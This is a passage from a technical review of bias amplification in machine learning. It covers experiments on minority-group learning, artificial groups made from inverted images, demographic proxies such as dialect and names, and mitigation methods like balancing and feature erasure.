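The researchers tested this on a real image network trained on pictures of which about 3% belonged to the minority. Moving from a stereotypical to a representative solution changed the weights by only 0.6% of their total length but took an average of 469 passes through the data.

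They also trained a network on US census records to predict who had a high income. High-income women, the exception cases, made up 3% of the training set. After reaching 90% accuracy overall, the network needed 416% more training to reach 90% for these women. When one of ten classes in an image dataset was cut to 1% of its usual size, the extra training ranged from 145% to 450%, and larger networks tended to need less.

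Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks. But the delays in learning minority examples are mainly delays in training accuracy, and a large network may catch up quickly by memorising those examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found perfect training accuracy for blond men in the CelebA dataset but poor accuracy on new photographs. Bachoc and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and a developer who follows their advice would need to check accuracy on minority examples outside the training set.

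### Wider accuracy gaps in balanced data

Training can also favour one group when the data contain no link between group and answer. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared two accuracy gaps. The expected gap, d̃, comes from training a separate model on each group. The observed gap, d, comes from training one model on both groups together. Their amplification factor is

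$$k=\frac{d}{\tilde d}$$

If k is above 1, joint training has widened the gap. On image tasks with groups of equal size, k was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a common image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. The simpler networks were inaccurate for every group, so the lower value is not necessarily better.

Bell and Sagun then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces, with the same number of photographs and spread of ages for each racial label. The network was least accurate for people whom annotators had labelled Black. Joint training produced a larger accuracy gap than separate training in all but one comparison between this group and another. Gaps relative to people labelled white were smaller than expected. Adding photographs of people labelled Black reduced the disparity, even though it made the dataset unbalanced.

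An accuracy gap between groups and an amplified correlation can each occur without the other. Suppose 20 of 40 women and 20 of 40 men are painting. Among the women, a model misses 2 painters and wrongly labels 2 other people as painting. Among the men, it makes 6 errors of each kind. It is 90% accurate for women and 70% for men, but it labels 20 people in each group as painting, so it adds no link between gender and painting. By contrast, the gender-only rule for the original 80 photographs is equally accurate for both groups but doubles the difference in painting rates.

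Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, provide a mathematical theory of the accuracy gap. They assume two groups whose features follow bell curves, labels that are a linear function of the features plus noise, and a simplified network with a random first layer and no non-linear steps. The numbers of examples, features and adjustable weights all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions. The theory compares test errors R₁ and R₂ for a joint model f̂ and for separate models f̂₁ and f̂₂:

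$$\text{ADD}=\frac{\left|\mathbb E R_2(\hat f)-\mathbb E R_1(\hat f)\right|}{\left|\mathbb E R_2(\hat f_2)-\mathbb E R_1(\hat f_1)\right|}$$

This is Bell and Sagun's ratio with errors in place of accuracies. The main theorem divides each group's error into a part due to systematic misfit, B, and a part due to noisy labels, V:

$$R_s(\hat f)\simeq B_s+V_s,\qquad V_s=\phi\sum_{j=1}^{2}\sigma_j^2\,h_{js}$$

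Here φ is the number of features per training example, σ_j² is the label noise in group j, and h_js measures how much that noise affects errors in group s. In a joint model, each group's error therefore depends on the label noise in both groups.

The formulas closely matched simulations and confirm that a gap can widen even when the groups are the same size and neither is linked to an answer. In one set of simulations, models with more weights than examples usually widened the gap, and widened it more the longer they trained, while smaller models usually narrowed it.

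In a test on a real image network, joint training narrowed the accuracy gap between groups instead of widening it. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then made 5% of the red digits' labels and 25% of the green digits' labels wrong. Networks trained separately on each colour differed considerably in accuracy because the green digits had many more wrong labels. A single network trained on both colours performed about equally well on each, since what it learned from red digits also applied to green ones. The theory predicts this result, but the experiment confirms only that joint training can narrow a gap.

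The effect of model size is also less consistent than the simulations suggest. Bell and Sagun found that widening ResNet-18 lowered k almost to 1, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger models helped the worst group once the groups in their simulation were balanced. The harm from large models in CelebA therefore seems to depend on how rare the exceptions are and how much clearer the group cue is than the intended feature.

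## When amplification appears: experiments with artificial groups

In CelebA, blond men are rare, gender is easy to see, and annotators supplied the labels, so it is hard to tell which of these facts makes a network exaggerate the link between gender and hair colour. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by creating artificial groups. They inverted the colours of some of the small pictures in standard collections, as in a photographic negative, and treated the inverted pictures as one group and the rest as the other.

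### Setting the correlation by hand

A picture of a shirt or a lion is not inherently more likely to be inverted, so a network that uses inversion to guess the label is relying on a correlation with no causal meaning. The researchers can make that correlation as strong as they like. Inversion also adds few new visual features, and networks detect it easily. In preliminary tests, a network recognised it in 100% of the pictures in Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and 96% of those in CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object and animal.

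Hall and colleagues turned each collection into a two-way task by labeling a random half of its classes positive and the rest negative. Some splits are easier than others, so they repeated most experiments with 20 random splits and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. They then inverted positive pictures with probability ½ − ε and negative pictures with probability ½ + ε. The table shows what different values of ε imply. The last two columns describe a rule that uses only inversion, which amplifies the correlation as much as possible.

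| ε | Ordinary pictures that are positive | Inverted pictures that are positive | Accuracy from inversion alone | Largest possible amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The 80 photographs of people painting correspond to ε = 0.25. Amplification here means the 2021 directional measure, from group to task, calculated on test pictures with the same ε as the training pictures. The experiments used residual networks, a common design for images, usually training them for 500 passes through the data.

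### Amplification at different levels of bias

When ε was zero, the networks showed no amplification. Bell and Sagun point out that this follows from the definition, since there is no correlation to amplify. At intermediate values, an 18-layer network on Fashion MNIST and a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 consistently amplified the correlation. Amplification generally grew with ε, then fell as the correlation became nearly perfect. It peaked at a lower ε on CIFAR-100, where the objects are harder to recognise.

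An ideal classifier would show much the same pattern. Under the formula given earlier for the most accurate guess, amplification peaks at an ε of about 0.27 when the evidence is weak (D = 1) and about 0.37 when it is strong (D = 3). So the rise and fall do not prove that training added any amplification beyond what the most accurate guesses would produce. Hall and colleagues did not estimate how much an ideal classifier would amplify on their pictures, so their totals combine both kinds of amplification.

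Amplification on CIFAR-100 was negative when ε was ½, the setting in which group and label always go together. The researchers suspect that the network sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted. At this setting, any such mistake can only weaken the link between group and label.

### Model capacity

Hall and colleagues varied the network's capacity, or how complicated a pattern it could fit, by changing its depth (8 to 110 layers), its width (4 to 64 channels in the first layer) and its weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In each case, amplification was high at very low capacity, fell as capacity grew, and rose again at very high capacity.

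They offer a different explanation for each side of the V. A network with little capacity can extract only easy features, so it depends on inversion. One with a lot of capacity can extract both kinds, but it may still use inversion to become more confident in its answers, which lowers the training loss. They did not test either explanation in these experiments.

The explanation for small networks fits the argument about weak evidence, because a network that recognises few objects can improve its accuracy by relying on inversion. The rise in amplification for large networks is more surprising, because test accuracy kept improving with depth and width, and better recognition of the objects should by itself reduce amplification. Either the largest networks gave inversion too much weight, or smaller ones gave it too little, in which case using it more would raise both accuracy and amplification.

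Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, a penalty nearly three times as strong. A developer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore choose a network that amplifies more than necessary. Hall and colleagues recommend checking amplification when choosing a network's size, penalty and training time, but this requires knowing each example's group.

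### Training data and overconfidence

The researchers also trained the 110-layer network on random subsets of CIFAR-100, from a tenth of the training set to all of it. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets, so every network received the same number of updates. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification was highest for medium-sized subsets and lower for very small and very large ones.

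The decline with large sets is expected if more examples help a network recognise the objects. For very small sets, Hall and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to accidental patterns and fails to learn the real correlation, so it cannot amplify it. That is possible, but inversion is so easy to detect that a few thousand pictures should be enough to learn it. Alternatively, a network that has memorised a small set may reproduce its proportions without exaggerating them, as Taori and Hashimoto discussed. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

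Large networks are often overconfident, for example by being right less than 90% of the time when they report 90% confidence. Hall and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\mathbb E\big[\,|\Pr(\text{correct}\mid c)-c\,|\,\big]$$

Here c is the reported confidence. This error and amplification rose together among high-capacity networks, but amplification fell as the error rose among low-capacity ones. As the training set shrank, the error kept increasing, while amplification rose and then fell. The researchers describe the relation as weak, and the abstract of a shorter version, *Bias Amplification in Image Classification*, does not list overconfidence as a correlate of amplification.

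### The first stages of training, and a swap

Measurements taken during training provide the clearest evidence of how training causes amplification. Hall and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with 110 layers, on CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3. Amplification was by far the strongest early in training, then declined as accuracy improved. It rose slightly each time they reduced the size of the training steps, including near the end.

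They also measured accuracy separately for each combination of group and label. The networks soon did well on pictures that followed the correlation. On the exceptions, accuracy started very low and improved much more slowly, which resembled the delay that Bachoc and colleagues found for high-income women. The researchers think the network first learns inversion because it is the fastest way to lower the loss. But inversion alone predicts the wrong label for a fifth of the pictures, so the network gradually learns to use the objects too.

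If this is right, the effect should reverse when the label is easier to recognise than the group. To test this, they swapped the roles of class and group. The network now had to classify pictures as inverted or not, and the object in each picture determined its group. The correlation strength, the pictures and the type of network stayed the same. This time the networks dampened the correlation early in training, but this effect largely disappeared later.

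A network can dampen the difference between groups without correcting for anything. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of the other are positive, and that the network mislabels 5% of both the positive and the negative pictures in each group. It will label 77% of the first group and 23% of the second as positive, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 54. The gap would widen if most of the network's errors gave pictures the more common label for their group.

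A network can still represent the easy cue even after amplification declines. *Complexity Matters* (2024) examined networks on artificial data where researchers could vary the strength of a misleading correlation and the complexity of the misleading feature. A simpler misleading feature or a stronger correlation slowed learning of the intended feature. The networks formed separate subnetworks for the two features and retained the misleading one even after fully learning the intended one.

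The early peak may not be universal either. In Subramonian and colleagues' theory, amplification in models with more weights than examples starts near zero and usually grows with training. But that theory concerns gaps in test error, so it does not directly contradict the result for inverted pictures.

### Blending two photographs

The swap compares only two levels of difficulty. To vary difficulty gradually, Hall and colleagues replaced inversion with a blend of two photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. One photograph determined the label and the other determined the group. In one example, the label photograph shows an aeroplane and the group photograph shows a bird. The network saw

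$$I=\eta\,I_{\text{group}}+(1-\eta)\,I_{\text{class}}$$

At η = 0 only the aeroplane is visible, at η = 1 only the bird is visible, and at η = 0.5 the two are equally prominent. The researchers could change η without changing ε, the strength of the correlation.

When η was low, the networks dampened the correlation. Once η passed 0.5, making the group photograph the more prominent image, amplification began to rise, and it became positive at higher values of η. The pattern held for all three values of ε tested. Hall and colleagues conclude that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

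This is good evidence for the condition under which amplification appears, but it doesn't establish the cause. Raising η makes the group easier to see and the class harder to see. When the aeroplane has almost vanished, guessing from the bird is most accurate, so even an ideal classifier would amplify. The early stage of training is better evidence of a preference for easy cues, because the networks did not yet use information about the objects that they later learned to use.

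Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, removed this ambiguity by making both cues perfect predictors of the label. Each half of a picture showed one of two things, such as a coat or a dress. The bottom half was the intended cue and the top half was the shortcut. They judged difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers after which a network's prediction for a picture stops changing. They trained an 18-layer network on each pair, then tested it with the top half blanked out.

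| Intended cue (depth) | Shortcut (depth) | Easier cue | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Intended | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digit (2.2) | Shortcut | 50.8% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Intended | 98.3% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Digit (2.2) | Shortcut | 50.5% |
| Digit (2.2) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Intended | 99.5% |
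| Digit (2.2) | Character with or without a white patch (1.1) | Shortcut | 68.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the networks in the second and fourth rows had learned almost nothing useful about the intended cue, even though it was fully visible and always right. The last figure is less certain because results varied widely across the four runs. Murali and colleagues measured reliance on a shortcut, not amplification, and their training data contained no exception cases to push a network towards the intended cue.

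They also found that which cue is easier to learn depends on the network. When a white patch appeared on the left of even digits and on the right of odd ones, a simple network that is sensitive to position learned to use the patch, but a network that processes pieces of the picture without regard to their position could not.

### From inverted pictures to race and gender

Inversion changes the whole picture in one consistent way, and the researchers know which pictures are inverted. Gender and race are less clear-cut, because a network may infer them from many weak signs, some of which are also relevant to the answer, and the annotators' labels may be wrong. Exception cases can also differ from the other pictures in more than the person's group. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the relative-difficulty condition than for any particular amount of amplification in real groups.

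Real groups also vary in how easy they are to recognise. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to identify patients' groups from several kinds of medical image. The AUC for sex was 0.64 from photographs of the retina, 0.72 from pictures of skin and 0.98 to 0.99 from chest X-rays. They explain why this matters with a simple identity, in which x is the image, y the diagnosis and a the group:

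$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a P(y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

If the image reveals the group, P(a | x) is close to 1 for the correct group, and a network can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the network applies the same mixture of rules to everyone.

Jones and colleagues then mislabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the mislabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Where it was higher, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more the easier the group was to recognise. But every AUC above 0.9 came from chest X-rays and every one below came from other kinds of image, so something else about X-rays might explain the difference. The experiment tested how networks learn from biased labels and did not measure amplification.

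*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared real demographic cues in photographs of faces. The researchers trained networks on photographs in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on photographs in which the three disagreed. Three very different types of network all relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and least on age, and this order stayed the same across ten runs. The researchers suggest that skin colour is an especially simple cue, because networks also preferred colour to shape in drawings. None of the three attributes fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

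Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, come closest to testing Hall and colleagues' results about capacity on real attributes. They trained networks to predict 40 attributes in CelebA while removing up to 99.5% of the weights, and measured amplification with a version of the 2017 measure that compares predictions with the test labels. Removing 90% of the weights barely changed amplification, but removing more than 95% increased it noticeably, even though accuracy was no lower than for the full network. This resembles the rise that Hall and colleagues found for very small networks. The increase did not appear in networks that learned only one attribute, which amplified much more before any weights were removed. For "oval face" and gender, their amplification was about 0.15, compared with 0.04 for a full network that learned all 40 attributes together.

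Several of the attributes with the most amplification were hard to see, including "pointy nose", which human raters often find difficult to judge, and "wearing necktie", because the necktie is often outside the cropped photograph the network receives. This fits the relative-difficulty condition, although the researchers did not vary difficulty themselves.

The results also count against overconfidence as a general cause of amplification. Networks with 99.5% of their weights removed had a lower average calibration error than full networks (0.013 compared with 0.054), but they amplified more. They also gave roughly twice as many uncertain scores. Adjusting the threshold for each attribute, without using group labels, almost eliminated amplification in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. Much of that amplification therefore came from how the networks turned uncertain scores into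 answers.

The type of network may matter as well as its size. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, compared image encoders within CLIP and found that vision transformers amplified gender bias more than convolutional networks, the kind Hall and colleagues used.

### More groups, generated images and text

Hall and colleagues tested only two groups and two-way image classification. Zhao and colleagues have since measured amplification across three groups in CelebA, but they grouped people by hair color (black, blond and brown), which is not a demographic category in the usual sense.

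*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators with a similar controlled design, using real faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The same trained model could weaken or strengthen this link between age and gender, depending on the settings used to generate images. A model's capacity and training therefore do not fully determine how much it amplifies such a link.

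In text, *BRIDGE the Gap* identifies the errors in automated scoring that widen the difference between English learners and other students. The difference grows when a model gives other students undeserved high scores and more often denies English learners high scores they deserve. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on an earlier finding that a feature's influence depends on how easily a model can extract it after initial training and on how much evidence later training provides. Its experiments found a similar preference for easily extracted features in reinforcement learning, but the features were not demographic.

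Language models go through several stages of training, and each might strengthen, preserve or weaken a correlation. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that Hall and colleagues studied only classifiers in controlled settings, and that researchers still lack studies that quantitatively trace bias from a language model's training data through all these stages to its outputs.

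## Stand-ins for group membership: why hiding or balancing the label is not enough

Hall and colleagues could have removed their artificial groups completely by turning the inverted pictures back to normal, but nobody can do that with data about people. A developer can delete the column that records gender or race, but other features, such as a first name, a dialect or an object in a photograph, often reveal a person's group. Researchers call these features proxies, or stand-ins.

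Deleting the group label, sometimes called "fairness through unawareness", is still a common proposal. It makes three assumptions, each of which can be false: that a model without the label cannot tell which group a person belongs to, that such a model will treat the groups alike, and that the deleted information had no legitimate use.

Many weak stand-ins can together reveal a person's group. Suppose that each of 100 words appears in 55% of women's biographies and 45% of men's, independently of the others. Counting these words identifies a person's gender about 84% of the time, and counting 400 such words does so about 98% of the time. Real words carry overlapping information, so counting them would be less accurate, but a model could still combine the weak cues that remain after the few most obvious words are deleted.

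### Biographies without names or pronouns

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested the deletion of gender cues on 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The researchers removed each biography's opening sentence, which stated the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They then repeated this with "scrubbed" biographies, from which they had also deleted the person's first name and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "Mr".

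Before scrubbing, the simplest classifier, which only registers which words appear, recognised 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons. Across occupations, the larger the share of women, the better the classifier recognised women compared with men (a correlation of 0.85).

The researchers removed first names and swapped the other gender words, for example "she" for "he", to test whether the gender words themselves mattered. This changed 5.5% of the simplest classifier's predictions and 12.2% of those of one that averages numerical representations of the words. The simplest classifier correctly labelled some female rappers only after the swap, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of these rappers as models.

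Scrubbing narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly the same, so it was worth doing. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the correlation with the share of women fell only to 0.74. The remaining gaps prove that the scrubbed texts still differed by gender. If x̃ is a scrubbed biography and y an occupation, complete removal would mean

$$P(\tilde x\mid \text{woman},y)=P(\tilde x\mid \text{man},y)$$

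If the scrubbed biographies of women and men in an occupation did not differ, any classifier that saw only those biographies would recognise women and men in that occupation equally often. The researchers also confirmed directly that the biographies differ, by training classifiers to guess gender from them, with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. These classifiers were right 65.5 to 68.2% of the time.

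It is harder to show that the occupation classifiers used this information. The words that most strongly indicated gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". A neural network trained to predict occupations gave these words more attention after scrubbing. Attention is a weight that determines how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of the text. This suggests the network used the words as stand-ins for gender, but the researchers did not delete them to see whether its predictions changed. Women and men in the same occupation may also have different specialisms. A classifier could then identify women's occupations less often because their specialisms were rarer in its training data, without using gender.

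*What's in a Name?* (2019) tested a training penalty that needs no gender labels, but it did little better. The penalty reduced the typical gender gap on the original biographies only from 0.173 to 0.165, and had even less effect on scrubbed ones. With a stronger penalty, the gap was 0.05 on the training data, but this smaller gap did not carry over to new biographies.

### How an imbalance compounds

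Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data. Because the classifier recognised female surgeons less often, their share of the correctly recognised surgeons was smaller:

$$\frac{0.146\times0.545}{0.146\times0.545+0.854\times0.71}=0.116$$

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this share always shrinks when the classifier recognises the smaller group less often than the larger one. If another classifier with the same error rates then screened only the surgeons in this pool, women's share would fall from 11.6% to 9.2%. After five rounds it would be 4.4%. In the researchers' simulations, the recognition gap also widened as women became rarer, which speeds up the decline.

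These calculations assume that each round's candidates are exactly the people the previous classifier recognised, which only loosely resembles real hiring. The 11.6% also leaves out people the classifier wrongly labelled as surgeons, so it doesn't measure bias amplification, which counts all of a model's predictions.

### Dialect

When the way a text is written stands in for group membership, deleting a short list of words can't remove it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. Without mentioning race, they put a tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 models, from GPT-2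 to GPT-4, and repeated the experiments with unpaired tweets.

The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they favoured conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed murder, they favoured the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show that dialect affects a model's answers, but not how much it would affect a real decision.

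The same models produced much more favourable adjectives when a prompt named African Americans. On a scale from −2 to 2, these adjectives averaged 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. The adjectives for speakers of the dialect averaged −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Larger models showed less prejudice against the named group but more against the dialect.

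These results suggest that a stand-in can affect a model's answers without the model first identifying the group. If the models had inferred a speaker's race and then applied their associations with the term "African Americans", their judgements should have been favourable. The models seem to have separate associations with the dialect, which training on explicit mentions of race did not change.

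Newer models still respond to dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Every model was less likely to label a text professional when it was in African American English, by an average of 77 percentage points, and less likely to label its writer hireable, by an average of 31 points. Eighteen of the 19 were also more likely to label the text toxic.

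First names had much smaller effects, and the effect on hiring was reversed. All 19 models were slightly more likely to call a person hireable if the text used a typically Black name instead of a typically white one (3 points on average). But 18 were less likely to call the person self-disciplined (6 points). Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and perhaps overcorrected, the bias that auditors most often look for. An audit that only changed the names on job applications would therefore miss the penalty for dialect.

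Part of the 77-point difference may be due to informality, since the dialect versions included spellings such as "gon'" and Törnberg did not compare them with informal standard English. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain their own results.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 tweet pairs. The models rated each text from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Ratings differed more between dialects when a model rated both versions of a tweet side by side, as it might when ranking job candidates, although this did not hold consistently across other Llama models.

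Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the differences further. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found a stronger bias when prompts named dialect speakers than when they only included dialect text. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, got favourable answers when they named African Americans. The results may differ because developers trained models to avoid disparaging a race but did not do the same for dialects.

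Kondapally and colleagues also tried to repair a model by training it on matched pairs to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. This narrowed the differences for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did not do so consistently when it rated them side by side.

### Unequal errors in clinical notes

A gap between groups alone does not show that a model uses a stand-in. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether hospital notes recorded current or past drug use. Llama-70B wrongly reported drug use in 66% of notes that recorded drinking but no drug use, compared with 29% of notes that recorded neither. When the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol, the 66% rate fell to 55%, so the model was using drinking as a sign of drug use.

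In the notes that recorded drinking, the false positive rate was 71% for men and 54% for women. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the model appears to use the patient's gender, but they did not test this by changing "he" to "she" in a note. The gap may instead arise because notes about men describe drinking differently or more often mention other things associated with drug use. The sample was also small. The percentages correspond to about 104 notes about men and 41 about women, so the 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points. Another model, Qwen-72B, made more errors for women (68%) than for men (61%) in these notes.

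Giving Llama-70B three worked examples reduced its errors to 53% for men and 37% for women but hardly changed the gap between them. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the overall rate further, from 66% to 34%. A more cautious model may also miss more real drug use, which the false positive rate does not measure.

### Balancing the examples

Developers can also leave the group cue in place and add examples that weaken its link with the answer. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* after finding that a classifier they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test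 set, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic, so "toxic" would be the more accurate guess when a comment contained few other clues.

The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity words. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity words into templates. Differences between identity words fell by 29% for false positive rates and by 16% for missed toxic sentences. Overall performance barely changed (AUC went from 0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not help, so the improvement came from the balancing rather than the extra data. Balancing still left most of the differences in place, and it required a hand-made list of identity words.

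Photographs are harder to balance because nobody can label everything in them. The COCO networks described earlier predicted that a person was a man partly from a keyboard, and a captioning model choosing between "man" and "woman" can do the same when the person is hard to see. Balancing women and men across the labelled objects does not remove the unlabelled ones, which may help explain why the attackers in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* still succeeded on balanced photographs.

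In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) measured how much the surroundings in a photograph reveal about a person's gender. They sampled equal numbers of women and men from each of four image collections used to test models for gender bias. A classifier that received only a list of the objects in a photograph identified the person's gender 71 to 81% of the time. One that received only an 8-by-8 grid of colours was right 56 to 68% of the time.

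These stand-ins also affect measurements of bias. One common way to measure bias is to ask a model questions about photographs of people, such as "Is this person selfish?", and subtract the share of "yes" answers for women from the share for men. Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs slightly without changing how people perceived anyone's gender. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured bias of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one collection of photographs. Changes in lighting, which reveals little about gender in most of the collections, usually shifted scores by less than 10%.

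The percentages are relative to the original score, so a small absolute change can look large when that score is low. They also ignore direction, so chance variation can only raise them. The lighting results help check for both problems and suggest that surroundings do affect the scores. The test therefore cannot isolate a model's response to gender itself. But a model that responds to what usually surrounds women in photographs can still rate women lower.

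### Disguising or erasing the group

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried to make demographic cues harder to learn by randomly rotating, stretching, shrinking and warping chest X-rays. This method, image augmentation, needs no group labels. The table compares networks trained on original and distorted images. The first two columns give the AUC for recognising each demographic attribute, averaged over its categories. The last two give the difference between groups in error rates for detecting ten medical findings.

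| Attribute | Recognition, original | Recognition, distorted | Error gap, original | Error gap, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.95 | 0.79 | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Age band | 0.87 | 0.73 | 20.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |

The AUC for medical findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724, and the benefit is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the gaps before and after overlap almost completely. For race, the interval was 1.0 to 10.0 points before and 0.7 to 9.7 after. The results also fit the proposed explanation poorly. The gap between racial groups shrank by only 5% even though race became much harder to recognise, while the gap between the sexes shrank by 22%, the largest proportional change, even though sex remained almost perfectly recognisable.

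The effects were larger on brain scans. The AUC for recognising sex fell from 0.86 to 0.56, and the gap in error rates between the sexes fell from 26 to 18 points. These figures are also imprecise, because the dataset had only 272 patients. A smaller gap at one hospital may not carry over to another, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues found with other training methods.

Adversarial removal adjusts a model's features during training so that a second network fails to guess the group from them. Wang and colleagues compared this method with augmentation and several others, and found that none was best for every group and measure. Choosing how strongly to penalise the model when its features reveal the group is also difficult. Brown and colleagues found that a version of this method made some models fairer but not others.

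A mathematical alternative is to erase particular directions from a model's features after training. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compares this with rebalancing, using a large collection of online comments that mention eight demographic groups. It measures worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among 16 categories, with toxic and harmless comments about each group counted separately.

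| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59% | 56% |
| Erasing feature directions | 65% | 65% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced examples | 72% | 72% |

RoBERTa is a stronger language model than BERT, but it started with the lower score, so better general language ability did not weaken the link between identity words and toxicity. Rebalancing lowered BERT's average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Erasure can lower accuracy far more, and it took about 15 points off BERT's accuracy on another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Erasure can also be incomplete. Kim and colleagues subtracted sex from the features of chest X-rays and found that some information about it remained.

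### When removing the group harms it

Some tasks need information about the group. One of Dixon and colleagues' templates for toxic sentences was "I hate all" followed by an identity word. A classifier that ignores that word loses part of the evidence that the sentence attacks people for who they are.

Ravuru and Srivastava found signs of this harm in a method that trains a small model only on suspected shortcuts and gives less weight to examples that this model already predicts confidently. They tried one list of shortcuts that contained only insults and another, proposed by a language model and filtered by statistical tests, that included words for six of the eight groups. With the second list, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones for all eight groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 66%, compared with 69% for the list of insults, although both were better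 than ordinary training.

The researchers think that weakening the link between identity and toxicity more strongly reduced false alarms but missed more abuse. A gay user of such a site would have fewer harmless comments blocked but would see more abuse of gay people. The comparison measures this harm only approximately, because the labels record whether a comment mentions a group, not whether it attacks the group. A developer who checked only how often the classifier flagged harmless comments would have preferred the second list for every group.

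## Language models that describe the typical person

When language models invent people for an occupation, they often give nearly all of them the same gender. This is modal output, which means giving the single most likely answer every time instead of varying the answers in proportion to how common they are. The argument that accuracy demands exaggeration applies to a classifier that must settle on one answer about a real person in a photograph. It does not directly apply to a language model inventing a nurse, because an invented nurse has no correct gender. If the model invents a thousand nurses, it could make men as common among them as they are among real nurses.

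A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token i with score z_i has the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature (T) of 1, a model samples words according to its own probabilities. If it gives "she" a probability of 75% and "he" 25%, it will write "she" 75% of the time at T = 1, 90% of the time at T = 0.5, and almost always as T approaches zero.

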